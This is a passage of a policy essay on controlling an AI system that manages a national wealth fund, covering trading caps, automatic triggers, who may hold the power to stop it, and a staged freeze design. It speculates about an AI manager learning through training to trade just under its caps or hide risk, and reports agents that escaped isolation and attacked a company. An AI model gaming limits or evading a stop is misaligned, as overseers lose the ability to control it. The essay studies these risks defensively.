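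Once the limits are in force, a minister can't use them to block a particular trade without changing a published number. But whoever chooses the numbers can stop the fund in advance. Suppose the fund owns $10 billion of domestic shares and a minister sets a limit of $10 million a day on selling them. The AI manager would need 1,000 trading days, about four years, to sell the shares, even though the rule looks like a precaution against disorderly trading. Changes to the limits therefore need as much protection as an order to stop. So does the data behind them, because anyone who can feed a false price to a trigger can set it off.

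Limits can also become too loose without anyone intending it. Citigroup raised one of its thresholds during the pandemic and left it there for two years.

A capable manager may also learn to trade just inside the limits, even without intending to deceive anyone. If its developers train it to earn high returns, and every stop lowers those returns, training will favour trades that do not cause stops. Some of this is harmless, since a manager that spreads a $20 billion purchase over ten days is doing what the turnover cap requires. It is more dangerous if the manager takes risks that the triggers don't measure. An option that costs $100 million may gain or lose as much money as a $2 billion holding of shares would, so a cap that counts only the price paid would miss most of the risk. The fund should count derivatives at the value of the assets they track.

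No case so far shows an AI manager learning to keep its trading just under a cap, but the fund can look for signs of it. If the manager's daily trading ends between 95% and 100% of its cap on 60 days a year, that probably isn't chance. The fund's staff could then check what the manager would have bought with a higher cap, and whether it has taken similar risks in another form.

### The case for human judgement

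People can respond to events that nobody thought to write a rule for. A fund that wrote its triggers in early 2026 would probably not have included one for a US export order that withdrew its model from all foreigners. People can also recognise a bad rule, as China's regulator did when it suspended the country's circuit breaker after four days. And they can ask what a trade is for. A sale of bank shares before an election may have the same effect on every trigger whether it comes from a fault, a hacker or sound analysis.

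Human supervisors can be slow, and they can also relax safeguards to keep trades moving. On the night of the nickel crisis, traders contacted the exchange's staff in Hong Kong and asked them to let higher-priced orders through. The FCA found that the staff saw this as their most important job because they had been trained to keep genuine trades moving. An internal report in 2021 had already described the practice of suspending the price bands and the risk that mistaken orders would get through. The exchange planned improvements with a new trading platform but had no firm date for it, and the practice continued.

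A national fund would face stronger pressure than a few phone calls from traders. The person on duty might owe their job to a minister who wants the AI stopped, or to one who wants it left running. Either minister could present the request as a matter of judgement, and there would be no published number to check it against.

### Triggers that slow trading while people decide

A fund can combine the two approaches, using triggers to limit the damage and people to decide what happens next. The mildest response is to reject one order and let the AI manager continue. If a limit on turnover or data is crossed, software could cut the manager's allowance to a tenth and call the person on duty. A full pause would follow only if a second trigger fired or the relative loss became very large.

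Suppose the AI manager starts buying the wrong shares at 2 a.m. The fund has a daily cap of $2 billion and an hourly cap of $500 million. By 2:40 the manager has used up the hourly cap, which triggers an automatic cut in its allowance to $50 million an hour. The person on duty does not answer the phone, and staff arrive at 7:40. By then the manager has bought $750 million of shares. If bad trades lose 1%, the fund loses $7.5 million. Without the trigger, the manager could have spent the full $2 billion and lost $20 million. If the alarm was false, the fund has delayed at most $1.25 billion of sound trades by a few hours.

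A full pause should cancel the manager's waiting orders but not sell its holdings. Wang and Saxena also tested stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a loss reaches a set level. In 400 of 450 simulated shocks, each sale pushed the price down far enough to trigger others, and the price fell by more than half. When reaching the limit only stopped an agent from trading, the agents no longer made the shocks much worse. CME designed its five-second pause to interrupt the same kind of chain reaction. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during that pause, according to CME Group. A fund's staff need similar freedom to correct mistakes while the AI is paused.

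The restart should also be gradual. After the 2010 pause, the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before, according to FIA, a futures industry association. An AI manager that resumed trading at full speed might find fewer buyers than expected. It could begin with a quarter of its normal allowance, which would also limit the loss if staff had misunderstood the fault.

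This design fails if people can easily undo the automatic part. The FCA notes that the Citigroup desk that monitored suspended orders also had the authority to release them to the market. On the day of the error, automatic controls suspended $163 billion of orders, so one hasty decision to release them could have done far more damage than the original mistake. Whoever restarts the AI manager should have to record what caused the alarm, and should not be able to loosen the limit that triggered it until the incident is over.

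People also need a way to stop the manager when no trigger has fired. A supplier might warn that its model has a hidden flaw, or an analyst might notice that the manager's explanations no longer match its trades. The low turnover cap helps most in these cases, because it lets the fund take a day to check the warning.

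## Dividing the power to freeze a national AI fund manager

A low turnover cap and automatic triggers can limit the losses from a faulty AI manager, but someone still has to decide whether to stop it for longer. Two American proposals from 2026 would create public funds from AI companies' wealth. Neither settles who could halt its fund's trading.

### What the fund proposals provide

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill would require every company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI to issue new shares until the US government owned half of it, and those shares would go into a fund. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from his office, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund a year could give everyone in America more than $1,000.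 Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress.

A seven-member commission inside the Treasury Department would manage the fund and vote its shares. The President would appoint the commissioners with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and three from lists submitted by the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

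That protection against removal may have no legal force after *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided 11 days after Sanders introduced the bill. The commission would manage federal property from inside an executive department, so the President could probably dismiss its members at will. If one party held the presidency and both houses of Congress, its leaders would also write all the lists.

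The bill sets no quorum or voting rule for the commission, and it has no provision for halting the fund's trades, freezing its assets or using an AI to manage it. Sanders instead wanted the commission to use its votes to block harmful decisions by AI companies. The fund might trade very little, because it would start with large holdings and could not be forced to sell them to pay the public.

The bill would require the commission to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, so it could defend almost any freeze as serving one of these five goals. Congress would also have to appropriate the money for payments to the public, so those payments could stop without anyone freezing the fund.

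OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April, in a document of policy ideas that its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes as "early and exploratory". Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes the passage on the fund, which could invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. Governments and AI companies would work out together how to finance it. The passage does not name a board, an investment manager or anyone who could stop the manager. Other parts of the document propose safety nets that start automatically and plans for containing rogue AI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

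The British magazine Prospect reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also proposed giving 5% of the company to a US national fund. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) was still asking who would choose such a fund's investments.

### Why so few AI systems are stopped

Other AI systems lack stop rules too. Perez studied about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded each case under a protocol fixed in advance. They recorded what stopped the system and who stopped it or, if nothing did, whether anything could have. About 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis had no stop.

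The reason varied with the kind of harm. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone usually had a practical way to intervene but no clear legal authority to use it. For vehicles, robots and AI agents, the technical means were mostly missing. A faulty AI fund manager would be an agent that does economic harm, so anyone trying to stop it could face both problems.

The 80% figure probably overstates how rarely people stop AI systems, because a database of harms will miss many systems that someone stopped in time. The two models may also have made some of the same mistakes. Perez's survey of 40 AI laws and policies is easier to check. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully explains when a stopped system may resume.

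An agent may also work around an attempt to stop it. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during a test, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A stop should therefore cut the AI manager's access to the gateway that sends out its orders, because a message telling it to stop trading would work only if the manager obeyed.

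### The case for and against a single holder

The simplest rule would give the key, meaning the authority to order a stop, to one institution.

An elected government is the only possible holder of the key that voters can remove for misusing it. It may also receive information that the fund does not, such as an intelligence warning that a foreign state has tampered with the model. But it has too many conflicts of interest. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that a government with large shareholdings in AI companies would want to relax rules and suppress competition to raise their value. Similarly, a government might leave a faulty manager running because it needs the fund's returns for its budget, or stop a sound manager because it faces an election.

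An independent board would know the fund's mandate better and have less to gain from a freeze. The Hoover Institution gives the example of a Canadian public pension fund whose board appoints the managers and sets the investment policy. Changing the law that governs the fund requires broad agreement among the provinces and the federal government. These protections reduce political pressure but cannot remove it. A board that chose the AI manager would also have a reason to delay a freeze, because stopping the manager would mean admitting a mistake.

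Central banks and financial regulators have staff who watch markets and can quickly reach exchanges and clearing houses. But their first concern is the market rather than the fund. In a crash, a central bank might block the fund's sales to support prices, even if selling was right for the fund. In Norway, the central bank manages the national fund, so it would be supervising itself.

Judges are harder to pressure, and they hear both sides and give reasons. But a court has to wait for someone to bring a case, and it has nobody watching prices overnight. It is therefore better suited to deciding whether a stop should continue than to starting one.

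The remaining option is to give no human a key and rely on automatic triggers. Nobody could then steal a key, or bribe or threaten the person holding it. However, triggers miss faults that nobody foresaw, and someone has to choose their limits. The fund's brokers, its custodian and the supplier of its AI model could also still cut it off for their own reasons, while nobody with a duty to the fund could stop it.

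### The sum for five holders

Each of these institutions is likely to fail for a different reason, so dividing the power among several can reduce both wrongful and missed stops. Suppose five people each hold a key. If the AI manager is sound, each has a 5% chance of wrongly voting to stop it. If it is faulty, each has an 80% chance of responding in time. These figures are assumptions, and the holders act independently of one another. The chance that at least k of n holders act is:

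Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

Here p is the chance that one holder acts, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders from n. There are ten ways to choose three holders from five, so the chance that exactly three wrongly vote to stop is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.11%. Adding the chances that four or five do so brings the total to 0.12%. The chance of a missed stop is 1 minus the same sum with p set to 0.8.

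| Keys needed | Wrongful stop, if the manager is sound | Missed stop, if it is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 26.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 67.2% |

Three keys are the best choice if false alarms are much more common than real faults, as is likely. In the earlier example of a fund with ten automatic triggers, ten years brought one real fault and about 25 false alarms. Over those ten years, the holders would make an average of 0.57 errors with two keys, 0.09 with three and 0.26 with four. Two keys would still be better than three if a missed stop cost more than about ten times as much as a wrongful one. Two also look best if false alarms and real faults are equally common, since the rates of missed and wrongful stops then add up to only 3%.

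The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the holders decide independently, because one false report could convince all five. If each false alarm has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of a wrongful stop with three keys rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, and requiring all five keys would still leave it at 1%. At least some holders therefore need their own access to the fund's trading records.

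Holders can also all fail to act for the same reason. Perez describes a February 2026 escalator accident at a station near Boston. A man fell, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and a few tried to help, but nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee arrived. He died ten days later. If ten riders had each independently been 80% likely to press the button, all ten would have failed to press it in about one in ten million such accidents. A fund should therefore name one holder who is on duty each day and must answer the call, so that nobody can assume someone else will.

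### When one government controls three holders

Suppose a stop needs three of five keys, and the government controls three of the key holders, so those three always vote together. The other two cannot stop the manager without them. The committee then makes mistakes as often as one person would, with a 5% chance of a wrongful stop and a 20% chance of missing a necessary one. Five independent holders would make both mistakes less often.

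This assumes the government is trying to do the right thing. If it wants an improper freeze, or wants to keep a faulty manager running, the holders it controls will vote as it tells them.

| Holders under government control | Chance that an improper freeze succeeds | Chance that the government can block a needed stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 18.1% |
| 2 | 14.3% | 48.8% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

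The top row shows the ordinary error rates, since a government that controls no holders can neither force a freeze nor block a stop. Controlling two holders already removes much of the protection, because the government then needs only one of the other three to make a mistake.

If the government controls three keys, requiring four would cut the chance of an improper freeze to about 10%, but the government could still block every needed stop. Who appoints the key holders therefore matters more than how many keys are required. If the Sanders commission decided by simple majority, four members from the President's party could decide everything.

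### An illustrative freeze in three stages

A staged rule can make a short stop easy to impose and a long freeze hard to impose. A rule with only one stage can't be both fast enough for an emergency and strict enough for a long freeze. The design described here is an illustration, and no fund uses it.

The fund's board, the central bank, the national audit office, the finance minister and the largest opposition party each appoint one key holder. The government gets a key because it may receive warnings that nobody else does.

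| Stage | Who must agree | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Any one of the five holders | 1 trading day |
| Extension | Three of the five | 10 more trading days |
| Long stop | A court, or two-thirds of all members of parliament | Until a date in the order, at most 90 days away |

Each stop lapses unless the holders, a court or parliament extends it. At every stage, the stop applies only to the AI manager's orders, so staff can still trade.

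The one-day pause also makes it easier to get three votes. With a whole day, each holder's chance of responding in time might rise from 80% to 95%. The chance of a missed extension would then fall from 5.8% to 0.1%.

If the first stage is easy to use, holders will sometimes use it wrongly. At the assumed rate, 25 false alarms would lead to about six wrongful pauses in ten years. If pausing a sound manager of a $2 trillion fund costs between $4 million and $40 million a day, as in the earlier examples, six one-day pauses would cost between $24 million and $240 million. The higher figure is about 0.01% of the fund. If the fund had no low turnover cap, or its software failed to enforce one, a fault could lose $1 billion in a single day, far more than all six pauses combined.

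#### Reasons and limits

A holder who pauses the manager must announce the pause immediately. Before the day ends, the holder must publish the suspected fault and the condition that would lift the pause. If three holders extend the pause, each must sign their name to the reasons. They may not extend the same pause twice.

The other holders confirm a pause by extending it. After two unconfirmed pauses in a year, a holder needs another holder's signature for any further pause that year. An honest holder can therefore make a mistake without losing the power to act alone. If one holder has lost that power, the other four would all fail to respond to a real fault only 0.16% of the time.

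#### Deputies and drills

Each holder has a deputy. If the holder and the deputy are each 80% likely to respond, at least one of them will respond 96% of the time, and the chance of getting fewer than three votes in time falls from 5.8% to 0.06%. But if either can cast the seat's vote at any time, more people can vote wrongly, and the chance of a wrongful extension rises from 0.1% to 0.8%. The deputy should therefore be able to vote only when the holder cannot be reached.

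Unannounced drills can test the 80% assumption. Monthly drills for five holders would give 60 responses a year, enough to estimate the rate to within about ten percentage points. Drills cannot test the 5% assumption, because they will not show how someone would react to a call from a minister.

#### Investments and payments during a stop

While the AI manager is stopped, staff follow the fallback portfolio, and payments to citizens continue. If a freeze could interrupt the payments, a government could threaten to withhold people's money unless the fund did what it wanted. Payments on the scale of the Sanders proposal would total about $350 billion a year, so the fund would need about $14 billion in cash to cover a stop of 11 trading days, or just over two weeks. The law should authorise the payments permanently, because if parliament had to approve them each year, it could stop them by doing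 nothing.

#### Restarting the AI manager

The AI manager doesn't restart automatically when a stop ends. The fund's board must first publish what went wrong and how it tested the repair, and the manager then returns with a small allowance. The holders don't vote on the restart, because if three of them had to approve it, a government that controlled three could block it forever.

The board could also delay the restart indefinitely under pressure from a minister. If the AI manager is not running again 30 days after the stop lapses, the board must explain why to parliament and say who will manage the fund instead. This makes the delay public but doesn't force anyone to restart the AI.

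### Attacks on the design

#### Serial pauses

If one holder could pause the manager every day, a minister who controlled that holder could stop it all year without anyone else's agreement. The yearly limit reduces this to two days, which would cost the fund at most $80 million. Even if all five holders misused their pauses, the manager would lose only ten trading days. A pause on the day of an important sale would do little damage, because the 0.1% turnover cap already limits the manager's sales to $2 billion a day.

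#### Packed appointments

A government that gains control of three holders can extend any pause to 11 trading days. It can also avoid the yearly limit, which counts only pauses that the other holders do not confirm. The three holders could order 23 of these pauses in a row, with a new pretext each time, which is enough to cover a year of 250 trading days.

To limit this attack, the design also needs to cap the holders' stops at a total of 22 trading days a year. Longer stops would need a court or parliament, even if the holders found a new fault. A packed committee could still freeze the manager for the last two weeks of an election campaign.

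Three controlled holders could also refuse to extend a stop that the fund needs. Any single holder should therefore be able to ask the court directly for an extension. The judge would have one trading day to rule, and the stop would continue during that day. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act gives a judge a similar deadline, but it lets the government file again after a refusal. Under this proposal, a holder who loses would need new evidence to file again.

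Appointing the holders in different years would slow a government down but would not stop one that stays in office for a decade. By then, it may have chosen the head of the central bank and the national auditor, who appoint two of the other holders.

#### Trading ahead of a freeze

Suppose the fund is selling a $10 billion stake in one company over several weeks, and a holder of the stop button plans to halt the sale. A friend of the holder could buy the company's shares before the halt is announced, expecting the price to rise when the largest seller stops selling. If the price rose by 2%, the friend would make $2 million on a $100 million purchase.

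The Sanders bill would put commissioners' shares in a blind trust, where someone else would manage them without telling the commissioners what they own. The same rule would be sensible for holders, but it can't prevent a tip to a friend. The low turnover cap helps more because it keeps the fund's daily trades small compared with the market, so stopping them usually moves prices very little. Announcing a pause immediately also leaves less time to trade on a tip. The financial regulator should still look for unusual trading in the period before every pause, because a holder's friend could profit if the pause interrupts a large sale of one company's shares.

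#### An absent quorum

A president or parliament can also weaken a committee by leaving seats empty. With two of the five seats vacant, all three remaining holders would have to agree to an extension. If each is 80% likely to respond, they would fail to reach three votes 49% of the time. Lowering the requirement to two would solve that problem but would reward a government for leaving seats empty.

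The Sanders bill gives the President 30 days to nominate a commissioner after receiving a list, but it sets no deadline for the lists or for the Senate's vote. In the staged design, when a seat becomes vacant, the deputy automatically takes it over with full powers and appoints a new deputy. The design can therefore withstand an attempt to keep seats vacant by stalling appointments, as long as every holder has a deputy from the start.

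#### An emergency law

A parliament can pass a law that freezes the fund and sets aside all these rules. If such a law needs a supermajority, the outcome can depend on whether the threshold is a share of votes cast or of all members. Norway's motion to pause ethical exclusions passed by 85 votes to 17, which is 83% of the votes cast but only just over half of the 169 members. It would have met a two-thirds threshold based on votes cast but not one based on all members.

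An ordinary law can't reliably impose a two-thirds requirement on later parliaments, because a simple majority may be able to repeal it. Unless the constitution protects the freezing rules, the design fails against a government that has a majority and is willing to act openly. The design would still prevent a minister from freezing the fund with a phone call or a private letter.

The Canadian pension fund has stronger protection because the federal government cannot change the law that governs it alone. A country without provinces could require in its constitution that any change to the freezing rules pass two votes in the legislature, with a general election between them. This requirement would also delay useful changes, so it should cover only who holds the keys, how many holders must agree and how long each stop can last. The fund could then correct a badly set trading limit without waiting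 for an election.
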